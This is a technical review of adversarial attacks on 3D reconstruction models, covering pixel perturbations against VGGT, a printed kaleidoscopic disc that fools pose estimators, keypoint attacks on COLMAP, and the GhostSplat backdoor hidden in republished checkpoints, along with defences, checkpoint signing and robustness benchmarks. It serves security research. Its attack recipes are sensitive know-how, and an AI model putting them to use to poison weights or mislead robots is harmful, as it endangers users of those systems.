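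The perturbations have to work together because VGGT compares every photograph with all the others. If a perturbation moves a wall towards the camera in one view, neighbouring views that still agree on the wall's position can correct the error. MVAP-G therefore exchanges information between photographs much as VGGT does. At every layer, its vector for a patch in one photograph draws on the patches in all of them. When Song and colleagues removed this exchange, VGGT recovered recognisable fragments of the scene from 32 views. The exchange made much less difference with one, two and four views, where it raised the average Chamfer distance only from 1.68 to 1.75.

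The table shows the Chamfer distance between VGGT's outputs from the altered and clean photographs, so a higher value means a stronger attack. The universal pattern is a single perturbation that the attacker adds to every image of every scene.

| Dataset | Views | Random noise | Universal pattern | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | MVAP-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLFF | 1 | 0.912 | 0.940 | 1.841 | 1.842 | 1.975 |
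| LLFF | 4 | 0.900 | 0.964 | 1.769 | 1.811 | 1.885 |
| LLFF | 8 | 0.941 | 0.980 | 1.803 | 1.817 | 1.857 |
| LLFF | 16 | 0.949 | 1.010 | 1.870 | 1.882 | 1.922 |
| LLFF | 25 | 0.982 | 1.043 | 1.834 | 1.925 | 1.910 |
| CO3D | 1 | 0.678 | 0.673 | 1.442 | 1.889 | 1.995 |
| CO3D | 4 | 0.666 | 0.675 | 1.718 | 1.892 | 2.016 |
| CO3D | 8 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 1.890 | 1.958 | 2.011 |
| CO3D | 16 | 0.632 | 0.673 | 1.643 | 1.875 | 1.999 |
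| CO3D | 25 | 0.672 | 0.659 | 1.913 | 2.000 | 2.047 |

MVAP-G scores highest in 11 of 12 configurations, counting two further tests on single images, although Song and colleagues write that it does so in every one. The exception is LLFF with 25 views, where the 20-step PGD attack beats it by 0.015. The results have no error ranges, so margins this small mean little in either direction. The comparison also stopped PGD early. The paper's loss curves show that PGD needs more than 25 steps to match the generator, so MVAP-G's real advantage is speed.

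Two other details weaken the comparison. CO3D, a collection of videos of everyday objects, also supplied training images for the generator, but LLFF did not. The universal pattern never does much better than random noise, but with several views it stays roughly level on CO3D and gets slightly stronger on LLFF, whereas Song and colleagues describe it as degrading sharply.

### Damage, or a change of scale?

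Photographs don't determine the overall size of a scene, so a reconstruction that is a hundred times too small but otherwise perfect is arguably undamaged, since multiplying every coordinate by 100 corrects it. Its Chamfer distance from the clean output would still be large, so researchers usually rescale one point cloud to fit the other before comparing them. The main text of the MVAP-G paper describes no such step, and the loss directly rewards shrinkage.

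The scores look like the result of shrinkage. VGGT was trained on scenes scaled so that the points lie at an average distance of 1 from the first camera, and it learned to output scenes of about that size. If an attack moved every point to the origin, which is the first camera's position, the average distance from the clean points to the collapsed cloud would be about 1. The average distance from the collapsed cloud to the clean points would be the distance from the origin to the nearest clean point, which is between 0 and 1.

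If the Chamfer distance in the table adds the two directions, as many implementations do, a reconstruction whose points have all collapsed to the origin scores between 1 and 2. The score is close to 2 when all the original points are about equally far away, as they are for an object seen from a few steps back. MVAP-G scores about 1.6 on single everyday photographs, 1.9 on LLFF and 2.0 on CO3D. This ceiling would also explain why the scores hardly change between 1 view and 25. In a test of the generator's components, the points ended up 0.008 from the origin on average, less than a hundredth of the normal scale.

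That tiny cloud might still have a usable shape, and a comparison after rescaling would show whether it does. However, the attack seems to do more than shrink the cloud. The paper's plots, averaged over 100 CO3D scenes with eight views, show that camera poses also get worse, and rescaling cannot correct a wrong rotation.

The effect of random noise is harder to explain. Song and colleagues call it negligible, but the noise produces distances between 0.5 and 1.0, while total collapse produces at most about 2. In a separate case study, PGD starts at a distance of 0.02 and reaches 1.82 after 20 steps. If a barely altered input gives 0.02, noise that gives 0.9 either was strong or disrupted VGGT considerably, perhaps by changing its estimate of the scale.

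The main text gives no values for ε or the strength of the noise, but it reports that the perturbed photographs measure 29.8 dB relative to the originals. MVAP-G's changes were therefore slightly larger on average than a budget of 8/255 allows.

Song and colleagues attacked only VGGT and tested no defence. They call the attack transferable, but they tested this only on new scenes, not on other models. AnySplat, which partly imitates VGGT, and VGGT-Ω would be obvious next targets. VGGT-Ω has no separate point map, but this probably doesn't protect it. MVAP-G was trained using only VGGT's points, yet it also degraded the depth maps and poses, which come from the same backbone.

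### A printed disc under the object

The second attack needs no access to the image files. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) placed objects on a disc made of 12 identical wedges. People who photograph an object from a few sides often stand it on a table. The table fills much of each picture, and pose estimators rely heavily on it.

The disc looks the same after every 30 degrees of movement around the table, so unlike wood grain, it doesn't distinguish movements that differ by a multiple of 30 degrees. If five cameras are spread evenly around the table, neighbours are 72 degrees apart. Two wedges of the pattern span 60 degrees, so it looks as if the camera had moved by only 12. For cameras 144 degrees apart, the nearest match is five wedges, or 150 degrees, which leaves an apparent movement of 6 degrees in the opposite direction. Matches on the disc support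 these small movements as exactly as they support the true ones. Only the object and whatever is visible beyond the edge of the disc can show which movement is correct.

Ding and colleagues also optimised the texture of the wedge against DUSt3R. They couldn't attack its rotations directly, because DUSt3R outputs point maps and a long alignment procedure computes the poses afterwards. So they looked for information about the camera's orientation in the point map. Across the image of a flat disc, each of the map's three coordinates increases in a direction that depends on how the camera is turned.

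To estimate it, they cut the disc in half along a line and subtract the average coordinate on one side from the average on the other. They do the same along a perpendicular line and combine the two differences into an arrow. Three such pairs of lines give an average arrow $\bar\tau_i$, in case the object covers part of the disc. For two views $a$ and $b$, the attack then maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{poc}=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{\bar\tau_i^{a}\cdot\bar\tau_i^{b}}{\lVert\bar\tau_i^{a}\rVert\,\lVert\bar\tau_i^{b}\rVert}$$

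where $i$ runs over the three coordinates. Each term is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so the sum reaches 3 when the point maps imply that both cameras face the same way. The optimisation ran for about 20,000 steps on rendered scenes with random objects, lighting and camera positions, and every 500 steps it restricted the colours to those a printer can produce. There is no ε here. The wedge can take any printable colour, and the disc lies in plain sight.

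When Ding and colleagues started from a plain disc and imposed no wedges, the loss still drove the optimisation towards a pattern with roughly six-fold symmetry. However, the resulting disc was a much weaker attack than the optimised wedges. In rendered tests, DUSt3R's pose score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.29 with the disc and 0.08 with the wedges.

The physical tests used 24 objects, including fruit, model animals and vehicles, placed on printed discs with a radius of 15 or 20 cm. Five industrial cameras photographed each one simultaneously, in five arrangements. The table gives the pose score, mAA(30), which is the AUC@30 used for VGGT expressed as a fraction of 1. Higher scores mean better poses.

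| Model | Ordinary tabletop texture | Same texture in 12 wedges | Optimised wedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| MASt3R | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Ray Diffusion | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Ray Regression | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| RelPose++ | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| PoseDiffusion | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The attack reduced DUSt3R's accuracy from nearly perfect to zero. The model placed the five cameras in almost the same position, so the five sets of points overlapped in layers. In one example, a banana on a disc almost disappeared from the reconstruction.

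Ding and colleagues optimised their attack against one model, but the other five lost between 60% and 94% of their score. Attacks transferred much less between splatting models, where a perturbation made for one lowered another's score by at most 1.1 dB. The middle column shows that a symmetrical disc made from an ordinary scan of a tabletop, without using any model, already causes much of the loss. This suggests that the attack transfers because the ambiguity is in the scene, where it can affect every model that relies on the background.

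The supplement to *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (2025) reports that, in rendered tests, wedges cut from a scan of grey ceramic tiles lowered DUSt3R's score from 0.67 to 0.10, close to the 0.08 of the optimised disc. An attacker could therefore print an effective pattern without knowing anything about the model.

The further drop from optimisation depended on the model. It was 0.31 for both MASt3R and DUSt3R, and 0.08 to 0.21 for the other four. MASt3R builds on DUSt3R, so this fits the idea that models with a common backbone share weaknesses, although one pair of models can't establish it. The study included neither VGGT nor any splatting model.

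Defences against adversarial patches usually find a suspicious region and blank it out. The main paper says the supplement discusses how these defences perform against the disc, but the published supplement contains no such discussion. It does say that small patches are largely ineffective against pose estimation, because a small area has little influence on the rest of the image. Blanking out the disc would remove most of the background that the models use, so a patch defence could do harm even if it found the disc every time.

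Even without an attack, DUSt3R's score in the same rendered tests varied with the surface, from 0.81 on a lawn texture to 0.57 on square wall tiles. The lawn was slightly greener on one side and browner on the other, which may have helped the model tell directions apart. Anyone who controls the setting could choose a surface like that, but a service that receives strangers' photographs cannot.

### Whether classical pipelines are safer

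Structure-from-motion has the geometric check that DUSt3R lacks, so it may resist these attacks better. Researchers have tried only one attack in this group, the disc, on both kinds of system. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* tests it on COLMAP, the most widely used structure-from-motion program, with a learned feature detector and matcher added to help with sparse views.

On the ordinary tabletop, COLMAP placed only 58.5% of the cameras and scored 0.00, because five photographs were too few for it. On the optimised disc it placed 97.3% and still scored 0.00. The false matches passed the geometric check because they were consistent with one another. A user who judged the result by the share of cameras placed would have wrongly concluded that the disc helped.

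COLMAP normally works well when it has plenty of photographs, and the relevant attack in that setting is *PoInit-of-View* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026). COLMAP matches points across photographs by comparing descriptors, which are short summaries of the edges around each point. The attack alters those edges so that the same point, such as a window corner, looks different from one view to the next. COLMAP isn't differentiable, so Wang and colleagues fitted a Gaussian splatting model to the scene and computed gradients on that instead.

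The attack altered 60% of the views by up to 16/255. On Tanks and Temples, a set of large real scenes, it reduced the share of cameras that COLMAP could place from 93.5% to 24.3%, while random noise only reduced it to 91.2%. In an auditorium scene, COLMAP placed only 7 of 298 cameras. The quality of reconstructions built on those cameras also fell, from 23.9 to 17.6 dB for Mip-Splatting, a variant of 3DGS, and from 21.6 to 16.2 dB for the NeRF system Instant NGP.

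Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem about when structure-from-motion breaks down. It puts the probability of failure at no less than

$$1-m\,\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\,\epsilon_c^2\,N\,p\big)$$

where $m$ is the number of image pairs that hold the reconstruction together, $N$ the number of keypoints per view, $p$ the chance that a keypoint still finds its match, and $\epsilon_c$ a margin. As an attack gets stronger, $p$ approaches zero and the expression approaches $1-m$, which is zero or less. The bound is therefore empty for exactly the attacks that destroy nearly all matches, and the case rests on the experiments.

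Those experiments suggest that COLMAP tolerates larger perturbations than feed-forward models do. Perturbations had a limited effect on COLMAP until the budget passed about 12/255, whereas DepthSplat's renders of one scene collapsed between 2/255 and 4/255. However, the conditions were far from equal, because the attack on DepthSplat could query its target hundreds of thousands of times and alter every photograph, while the attack on COLMAP worked through a stand-in and left 40% of the views clean. Nobody has published a fair test that gives both systems the same photographs and both attackers the same access.

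It is also unclear how visible the changes to the photographs given to COLMAP were. Wang and colleagues report an average PSNR of 27.8 dB between clean and altered views over five scenes, but 22.3 dB in another table. The second figure can't be right for a 16/255 limit, since changing every pixel by the full 16 levels would still give 24.0 dB.

*PatchPoison* (Wadekar, Bachina and colleagues, 2026) uses no gradients. It pastes a 12 × 12-pixel checkerboard into the same corner of every 800 × 800 image, which creates sharp, distinctive keypoints that match perfectly from view to view. No fixed point in the scene would stay at the same pixel while the camera circles an object, but COLMAP still treats the squares as part of the scene. Reconciling them with the real matches distorts the estimated camera positions. On eight synthetic scenes, the average quality of the splatting models fitted afterwards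 fell from 33.0 to 18.1 dB.

In a variant with a larger patch, the attack worked when half of the images were marked, but results were erratic when only a quarter were. Real scenes were also harder to attack. On Mip-NeRF 360, which contains gardens and furnished rooms, a patch 2% as wide as the image left renders at 30.6 dB, and it took a patch 25% as wide to lower them to 15.6 dB. Natural texture produces so many genuine keypoints that those from a small checkerboard no longer dominate.

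Wadekar and colleagues suggest that DUSt3R and MASt3R may be more resilient because they avoid explicit keypoint matching, but they didn't test either model. The supplement's remark about small patches is consistent with this. If they are right, feed-forward and keypoint-based methods have partly different weaknesses. A checkerboard in the corner misleads COLMAP but might not affect DUSt3R, and a perturbation computed on VGGT's weights may well have no effect on COLMAP.

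Classical pipelines have a practical advantage when an attack destroys matches, because the failure is easy to detect. A program can stop and warn the user when it has placed only 7 of 298 cameras, whereas VGGT returns a full set of points and cameras however wrong they are. Reprojection error, the usual measure of fit, is a less reliable warning sign than the number of cameras placed, since in the auditorium it was lower after the attack than before. However, the number of cameras is also misleading when the attack uses the disc.

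### Perturbations as protection

Wadekar and colleagues present *PatchPoison* as a way for people who publish photographs of their homes or belongings to stop strangers from building 3D models from the images. Wang and colleagues break the same software in a similar way, but describe the person doing it as an attacker.

*Geometry Cloak* (2024), the attack by Song and colleagues on single-picture models, is also presented as a way to protect owners, in this case artists. Three of its authors later built MVAP-G, and the loss that shrinks VGGT's points to the origin comes from the cloak. The 2026 study treats the technique as a threat to robots and self-driving cars.

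Besides ruining a copy, the cloak can plant letters in a stolen model as evidence of copying. The letters make the cloak only slightly less destructive. At 8/255, copies scored 14.0 dB with a letter and 12.9 dB without one. An owner can also use the cloak to remove a chosen part, such as an animal's tail or head, from copies. The owner runs the reconstruction model on the picture, deletes the part from the resulting point cloud in an editor, and then uses PGD to pull the model's prediction towards the edited version.

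A perturbation that protects a picture from being reconstructed has to keep working for longer than one used in an attack. An attacker who submits a picture to a reconstruction service needs the perturbation to work only once, on the model running that day. An owner can't change the picture after publishing it, and a copier can wait for a newer model or try a purifier that removes the perturbation.

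Ordinary handling of image files may weaken the cloak. In tests, copies made from the unaltered protected picture scored 11.1 dB relative to the unprotected result. JPEG compression raised the score to 14.7 dB at quality 90 and to 20.1 dB at quality 60, about the score that random noise gave in the main experiments. Halving the resolution raised it to 19.1 dB. Websites routinely compress and shrink uploaded pictures, so much of the protection could be gone before a copier sees the picture.

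A reconstruction service that compressed its uploads would weaken hostile perturbations of the same kind, but it would also remove the artists' cloaks. The published algorithm doesn't account for compression when it optimises the cloak. Adding a differentiable approximation of JPEG to the optimisation might help the cloak survive compression, but an attacker could use the same method.

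## Backdoors in downloaded weights, and a proof about consistency checks

The attacks covered so far leave the model's weights unchanged. Against VGGT, one fixed pattern added to every image of every scene did little more damage than random noise. An attacker who can change the weights beforehand can train the model to respond to such a pattern. Gao and colleagues did this in *GhostSplat*, the first such backdoor for feed-forward splatting.

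Earlier backdoors for NeRFs and 3DGS each affected a single scene. *GaussTrap* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) hid a false picture in one fitted 3DGS scene, visible only from a chosen viewpoint. The risk is limited to people who download that scene. Users of a feed-forward model reconstruct all their scenes with the same checkpoint (a file of trained weights), so one altered file can affect all of them.

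### A republished checkpoint and a faint pattern

The attacker in *GhostSplat* downloads a model's public weights, fine-tunes them and publishes the result, perhaps as a "v2". The victim downloads this version and uses it without retraining. The attacker must also add the pattern to the victim's images digitally, during capture, preprocessing or transmission.

The second requirement, being able to alter the input images, is demanding, and an attacker who meets it could also run PGD on the original public weights. But PGD needs a new computation for each scene, whereas the backdoor uses the same pattern every time, requires no knowledge of the scene or the cameras, and produces content the attacker has chosen.

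The main version of the pattern is a set of smooth stripes with an amplitude of 0.03, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. That is about 7.7 levels out of 255, just inside the 8/255 budget of the earlier attacks. About half of the fine-tuning samples carry the pattern, and the model has to render them with a false object in the scene. It has to render the true scene for the rest, which carry other perturbations or none. Random compression, blur, noise and resizing during training help the backdoor survive ordinary image handling.

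The attacker gives the false object a fixed position in 3D space and adds it to each training picture where it would appear from that viewpoint. When Gao and colleagues put the object in the same place in every picture, the model did not learn the backdoor at all.

### How the pattern redirects matching

The pattern acts on the matching scores that models such as MVSplat compute for each candidate depth. For a pixel $p$ and a depth $d$, the score can be written as

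$$C(p,d)=\langle f_0(p),\,W_d f_1(p)\rangle$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the features of the two photographs and $W_d$ warps the second onto the first as if the surface lay at depth $d$. Normally the true depth wins. Let $\Delta$ be its lead over a false depth $d^\star$ that the attacker wants. If a pattern of amplitude $\varepsilon$ shifts the scores towards $d^\star$ by $G\varepsilon$, the false depth wins once

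$$G\,\varepsilon\ \ge\ \Delta$$

The gain $G$ measures how strongly the altered weights respond to the pattern. An attacker can make up for a fainter pattern by training a larger gain, so the inequality sets no minimum amplitude. The limit comes from the need to keep clean images looking right. Gao and colleagues present this as a simplified account, which assumes the features respond linearly to the pattern.

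They checked it inside MVSplat on 40 scenes. With the pattern present, the probability assigned to depths near $d^\star$ rose from 1.5% to 8.2%, mostly around the place where the false object should appear. This increase was predicted, but over 90% of the probability stayed at other depths. The error in log depth, measured against $d^\star$, fell from 1.99 to 1.18. If these are natural logarithms, the depth went from being off by a factor of about seven to about three. Redirected matching is therefore probably only part of the mechanism. Fine-tuning changed every weight in the network, including those that set colour and opacity.

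### How often it works

The table gives success rates on scenes that the attacker did not use in training. ACID is a collection of drone videos of coastlines.

| Model | Dataset | Effect | Scenes | Success | After JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pixelSplat | RealEstate10K | insert object | 200 | 96% | 98% |
| pixelSplat | RealEstate10K | delete object | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| pixelSplat | ACID | insert object | 13 | 77% | 77% |
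| DepthSplat | RealEstate10K | insert object | 38 | 79% | 74% |
| MVSplat | RealEstate10K | insert object | 40 | 75% | 70% |
| MVSplat | ACID | insert object | 20 | 67% | – |

The best results, 96% and 100%, both come from pixelSplat and depend on how far apart the cameras were. The angle between the two photographs averaged 21 degrees in scenes where insertion failed and 7 degrees where it succeeded. In the successful scenes, the object typically stayed within two pixels of its correct position as the viewpoint moved.

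Gao and colleagues observed no false activations on clean images. At 95% confidence, that puts the true rate below about 1.5% with 200 scenes, but it could be as high as 14% with 20.

To delete an object, the backdoor leaves a void where the object was. The score is one minus the average brightness of a window around that spot, and anything above 0.3 counts as a success. Any window with an average brightness below 0.7 would therefore count as a deletion, and many ordinary indoor photographs are darker than that. Unless the scoring involved a further step, it is hard to see how clean images could produce no false positives. The depth maps are better evidence, because in every test scene the pattern pushed the surface at that spot backwards, by a median of 1,200%. A robot that plans its path from depth could miss an obstacle there, although the study did not include a planner.

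On clean images, the altered pixelSplat and MVSplat scored almost as well as the originals. DepthSplat's SSIM fell from 0.940 to 0.897, which a careful user might notice.

A fine checkerboard with an amplitude of 0.01, or 2.6 levels out of 255, still succeeded in 91% of scenes. But it was no harder to see than the stripes by the study's own measure. Its LPIPS distance from the clean image was 0.16, compared with 0.11 for the stripes at an amplitude of 0.03. In a smaller test with the same kind of checkerboard, JPEG compression cut the success rate from 80% to 10%. A service that compresses uploads would probably stop the checkerboard, but not the stripes.

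The attack succeeds less often when the attacker can alter only one of the two photographs. The object appeared in 56% of new views when only the first photograph had the stripes, and in 5% when only the second did. The rates differ because the object's position is defined relative to the first camera.

Training the backdoor takes many poisoned samples. Over 4,000 steps, it failed completely when 5% or 10% of the samples carried the pattern, but reached 75% success when a quarter did and 90% when half did. A smaller share also meant fewer poisoned samples in total, so longer training might work at 10%. This doesn't hinder an attacker who controls the whole training set, but it would hinder one trying to slip altered videos into an honest research group's dataset, because a quarter of RealEstate10K is a lot of video.

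### Why restoring consistency changes nothing

One defence is to require that different views of a scene agree, and to repair them where they don't. Requiring agreement removes some attacks when a program fits a scene to many photographs. *StealthAttack* (Ke, Xie and colleagues, 2025) pasted a false object into one training photograph of each of seven scenes. Ordinary 3DGS fitting dropped the object every time because it conflicted with the other photographs. To make the object appear, the attack had to plant Gaussians in sparsely filled parts of the initial point cloud.

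Gao and colleagues prove that the same principle cannot remove a backdoor from the output of a feed-forward model. Their Proposition 2 takes five short steps:

1. Fix a set of viewpoints, and let $\mathcal F$ be the class of all scenes that the model's format can represent. Rendering a scene $\mathcal G$ from every viewpoint gives a set of pictures $\mathbf R(\mathcal G)$.
2. Let $\mathcal M=\{\mathbf R(\mathcal G):\mathcal G\in\mathcal F\}$. This contains every set of pictures that agree with one another, in the sense that a single scene could have produced them all.
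3. A pure consistency defence takes some pictures $\mathbf Y$ and returns the closest consistent set, $D(\mathbf Y)=\arg\min_{\mathbf Z\in\mathcal M}\lVert\mathbf Z-\mathbf Y\rVert$.
4. A feed-forward model outputs one scene from $\mathcal F$, and all of its renders come from that scene. They therefore already belong to $\mathcal M$.
5. Choosing $\mathbf Z=\mathbf Y$ gives a distance of zero, and any other choice gives more. So $D(\mathbf Y)=\mathbf Y$, and the defence returns the pictures unchanged.

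The argument holds with or without a backdoor, because the views of a single scene agree with each other even when the scene is wrong. It applies equally to a perfect reconstruction, to a room with a phantom object in it, and to the ruined scenes that *AdvSplat* produced with intact weights.

An experiment with a practical version of the defence, which takes the median across five views, fits the proof. The defence removed an artificial object present in only one view, reducing the success rate from 100% to 0%, but against the real backdoor the rate stayed at 98%.

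Gao and colleagues also tried to train a backdoor whose object appears in one view but not the other. It failed in every test, but the two viewing directions differed by only about 0.2 degrees at the object, and a Gaussian's colour can vary only gradually with direction. They estimate that an object visible only within a 15-degree cone would need a much finer description of colour than these models use. A model with that description, trained on widely spaced views, might learn such a backdoor. The proposition would still hold for that model, because $\mathcal M$ would grow to include the new scenes.

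### What the proposition leaves open

The proof covers only defences that check whether the renders agree with each other. It does not cover detectors that search the input images for the pattern, or semantic checks for objects that do not belong in the scene, such as a traffic sign in a bedroom. It also excludes fine-tuning, which changes the model that produces the scene, and comparisons with a trusted reference, such as the output of a model known to be clean.

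The input photographs might expose the false object, since it does not appear in them. A pose-known model is given the input camera poses, so a program could render the scene from those poses and compare the renders with the photographs. The attack places its object straight ahead of the first camera, where a solid block of colour should stand out. Gao and colleagues did not test this check. An attacker who expected it could try to hide the object from the input viewpoints, though this looks difficult when the other views are close by.

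### Attempts to remove the backdoor

Gao and colleagues tried seven defences on one altered pixelSplat checkpoint, starting from a success rate of about 98%.

| Defence | How it works | Success afterwards | Loss of clean PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-view median | keeps what five views agree on | 98% | – |
| STRIP | blends other images into the input and watches the output | reduced, not removed | – |
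| Neural Cleanse | searches for the pattern that sets off the backdoor | found a wrong pattern | – |
| Band-stop filter | removes the pattern's frequencies from the input | 0%, or 90% with a shifted pattern | 5.9 dB |
| Fine-Pruning | removes units that clean images hardly use | about 90% | 11 dB |
| Fine-tuning at a rate of 0.0001 | retrains gently on clean scenes | 60–80% | none |
| Fine-tuning at a rate of 0.0003 | retrains harder on clean scenes | 0% | none |

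STRIP, Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning were developed for image classifiers, and none transferred well. Neural Cleanse returned a pattern with an amplitude of 1.15, which is larger than the range of pixel values and nearly 40 times that of the real pattern.

The band-stop filter blocked the original pattern, but an attacker who switched to other frequencies regained a 90% success rate. Switching probably requires a new checkpoint, because a pattern with shifted frequencies triggered the backdoor in only 1% of scenes on the existing one. An attacker who had already released the weights could not easily respond to a filter the user chose afterwards, though the user would still lose 5.9 dB on every clean scene.

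Only the more aggressive fine-tuning removed the backdoor, with no measured loss of quality. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was three times the attacker's. This is encouraging, but it is one result on one checkpoint, and Gao and colleagues did not test a backdoor built to withstand fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also requires clean scenes and suitable hardware. Consumer graphics cards can be enough, since Xu and colleagues report training DepthSplat from start to finish on four of them.

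Fine-tuning on clean photographs for 1,000 steps did not remove the scene-specific backdoor in *GaussTrap*, and it lowered quality at the training viewpoints from 32.6 to 27.8 dB. Deleting 40% of the Gaussians did not remove the backdoor either. Hong and colleagues say this is because the malicious Gaussians are entangled with the rest of the scene. Fine-tuning probably also failed because clean photographs from other angles hardly constrain Gaussians that matter only from the trigger viewpoint.

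MVSplat, pixelSplat and DepthSplat all require camera poses, and nobody has tested a backdoor of this kind on a pose-free model, where the attacker could also target the predicted cameras. It is also unknown whether a backdoor hidden in a backbone such as MASt3R would survive in the models built on it. It might, since gentle fine-tuning left the pixelSplat backdoor mostly working.

### Checking where the weights came from

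The backdoor doesn't affect users who run the original weights, so checking a file's origin takes less work than trying to repair it. The simplest tool is a checksum. SHA-256 turns a file into a 64-digit hexadecimal number, which changes if even one weight changes.

DepthSplat's *Model Zoo*, the download page for its checkpoints, puts the first eight hexadecimal digits of each file's checksum in the file name so that users can check their copy. This catches damaged downloads but is weak protection against an attacker, because eight digits allow only about 4.3 billion combinations, and one computer can try variants of a malicious file until the digits match. The model card *AnchorSplat Checkpoints*, for another splatting model, lists all 64 digits. Even a full checksum helps only if it comes from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, displays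 a full checksum for a third-party copy of Chen and colleagues' MVSplat weights, but it is the checksum of whatever file the uploader supplied.

Copies and new versions are so common that a malicious "v2" would not look odd. Xu and colleagues released retrained DepthSplat models in March 2025, with a note that scores may differ slightly from the paper's. The project *VolSplat* offers its own trained versions of pixelSplat, MVSplat and DepthSplat for comparison. Another Hugging Face user has uploaded the pixelSplat checkpoints of Charatan and colleagues. The site labels these files "Safe" beside a list of the code they import when loaded, but a scan for dangerous code can't detect a backdoor that consists of ordinary weights. The account name doesn't guarantee safety either, because attackers can register abandoned names and publish their own models at the old addresses, as Unit 42's *Model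 Namespace Reuse* describes.

A digital signature ties the files to an identity. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, released a standard for signing models in which one signature covers the checksums of all the files in a release. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, explains that users must first decide whose identity they trust. A valid signature then proves that nobody has altered the files since that party signed them. DepthSplat's download page offers checksums but no signatures. If its developers signed their releases and users insisted on that signature, users would be protected from altered copies, although someone could still sign a poisoned "v2" under another name.

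NVIDIA already signs models with the OpenSSF standard, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators still have to set up signature checks by hand for the models their servers download. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) adds that signing only the weights leaves the surrounding code and configuration open to change, and that signing the whole bundle is rare on open model hubs. Altered preprocessing code could add *GhostSplat*'s pattern to every image, which would give the attacker the access to the photographs that the backdoor needs.

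## Benchmarks of noise, blur, poor light and wide viewpoints

Photographs are often dark, blurred or taken from viewpoints too far apart, and a reconstruction model can fail on them without any attacker. Two recent benchmarks measure these failures. One degrades the photographs while keeping the camera path fixed, and the other uses clean photographs spread over a wider angle.

### How RealX3D produces bad photographs

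Many benchmarks add blur or fog to clean images by computer. Liu, Bao and colleagues (2025) produced most of the damage in *RealX3D* physically. They ran a camera along rails in 15 rooms, once in good conditions and again along the same path in bad ones, so nearly every bad photograph has a clean version taken from the same position. A laser scanner recorded the true shape of each scene. The benchmark contains 55 scenes with roughly 30 photographs each.

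For low light, the exposure dropped from 1/10 to 1/400 of a second, which leaves a fortieth of the light. A smoke machine filled sealed rooms, and a glass plate in front of the lens added reflections. Objects rearranged between shots or moved during the exposure simulated clutter and passers-by. For defocus, the lens was set for 0.4 or 0.6 metres when the scene lay 3 to 5 metres away. Only the motion blur is synthetic. It was made by fitting a 3D scene to the sharp photographs, rendering 64 views along a path of 2 or 6 centimetres, and averaging them.

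The study tested four feed-forward models: VGGT, Pi3 (a similar model whose output does not depend on the order of the photographs), MapAnything (which also predicts the true size of the scene) and Depth Anything 3. It scored their estimates of cameras, depths and points but not renders of new views, so the results don't carry over directly to splatting models such as DepthSplat. A model also has far more chances to recover from a bad photograph when it has thirty photographs than when it has two.

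The table gives two scores for each model, both out of 100. The first, AUC@5, is a stricter version of the AUC@30 used earlier, with a cut-off of 5 degrees. The second, the F1 score of the point cloud, combines the share of predicted points within 5 cm of the scanned surface with the share of the surface that has a predicted point within 5 cm.

| Photographs | VGGT | Pi3 | MapAnything | Depth Anything 3 |
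|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.1 / 22.4 | 86.6 / 38.0 | 61.2 / 78.2 | 89.7 / 63.6 |
| Low light | 81.9 / 10.1 | 83.3 / 23.3 | 42.4 / 64.4 | 59.1 / 45.2 |
| Smoke | 82.9 / 16.9 | 85.0 / 25.2 | 47.1 / 49.1 | 48.4 / 41.4 |
| Moving objects | 82.0 / 12.1 | 81.7 / 16.8 | 47.5 / 20.2 | 54.9 / 22.2 |
| Reflections | 82.9 / 10.9 | 84.1 / 22.2 | 58.4 / 36.1 | 88.7 / 28.5 |
| Strong defocus | 81.1 / 11.9 | 57.8 / 23.7 | 35.7 / 67.9 | 54.0 / 57.7 |

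### Why cameras and surfaces fail differently

Liu and colleagues conclude that blur does the most harm to camera poses, while moving objects and reflections do the most harm to point clouds. For Depth Anything 3, strong defocus cut the pose score by 40% but the point-cloud F1 score by only 9%. Reflections barely affected its poses but more than halved its F1 score.

This is probably because blur makes every match between photographs slightly less precise, which matters more for the camera estimates than for surfaces that only have to be accurate to within 5 cm. A reflection leaves the rest of the picture sharp, so the model can still locate the cameras, but it adds a layer of objects that aren't where they appear to be.

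The conclusion doesn't hold for every model. Smoke degraded Depth Anything 3's pose estimates more than blur did. VGGT's point clouds were worst in low light, and Pi3's were worst when the exposure varied between photographs, with an F1 score of 13.5. The scores for moving objects can also mislead, because the reference is a scan of the static scene and a model loses points for correctly reconstructing a passer-by.

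The pose errors are smaller than the percentages suggest. If errors above a cut-off $T$ count as $T$, then

$$\text{average error}\approx T\,(1-\text{AUC@}T)$$

where AUC is a fraction of 1. Averaged over all degradations, AUC@20 fell from 97.4 to 89.6 for Depth Anything 3, the most sensitive of the four. Its average error therefore rose from about 0.5 to 2.1 degrees. VGGT's rose from 0.7 to 0.9. By contrast, when DUSt3R scored 0.00 on the printed disc, nearly all of its errors must have been 30 degrees or more.

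Which model is most robust depends on the measure. Liu and colleagues favour VGGT and Pi3, whose pose scores dropped least. But VGGT's F1 score for point clouds fell by 38% on average, compared with 29% for MapAnything. MapAnything's F1 score on bad photographs was also more than twice VGGT's on clean ones. The scoring may explain some of that gap. Liu and colleagues rescaled depth maps to true size before measuring their error, but they don't mention doing the same for point clouds. Skipping that step would favour a model that predicts true size.

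### Where classical methods stop working

Liu and colleagues write that feed-forward models remain effective in conditions where structure-from-motion often fails. They computed the reference cameras from the clean photographs because COLMAP could not recover accurate cameras from the degraded ones. They don't publish COLMAP's scores on the degraded photographs, so the size of the feed-forward models' advantage is unknown.

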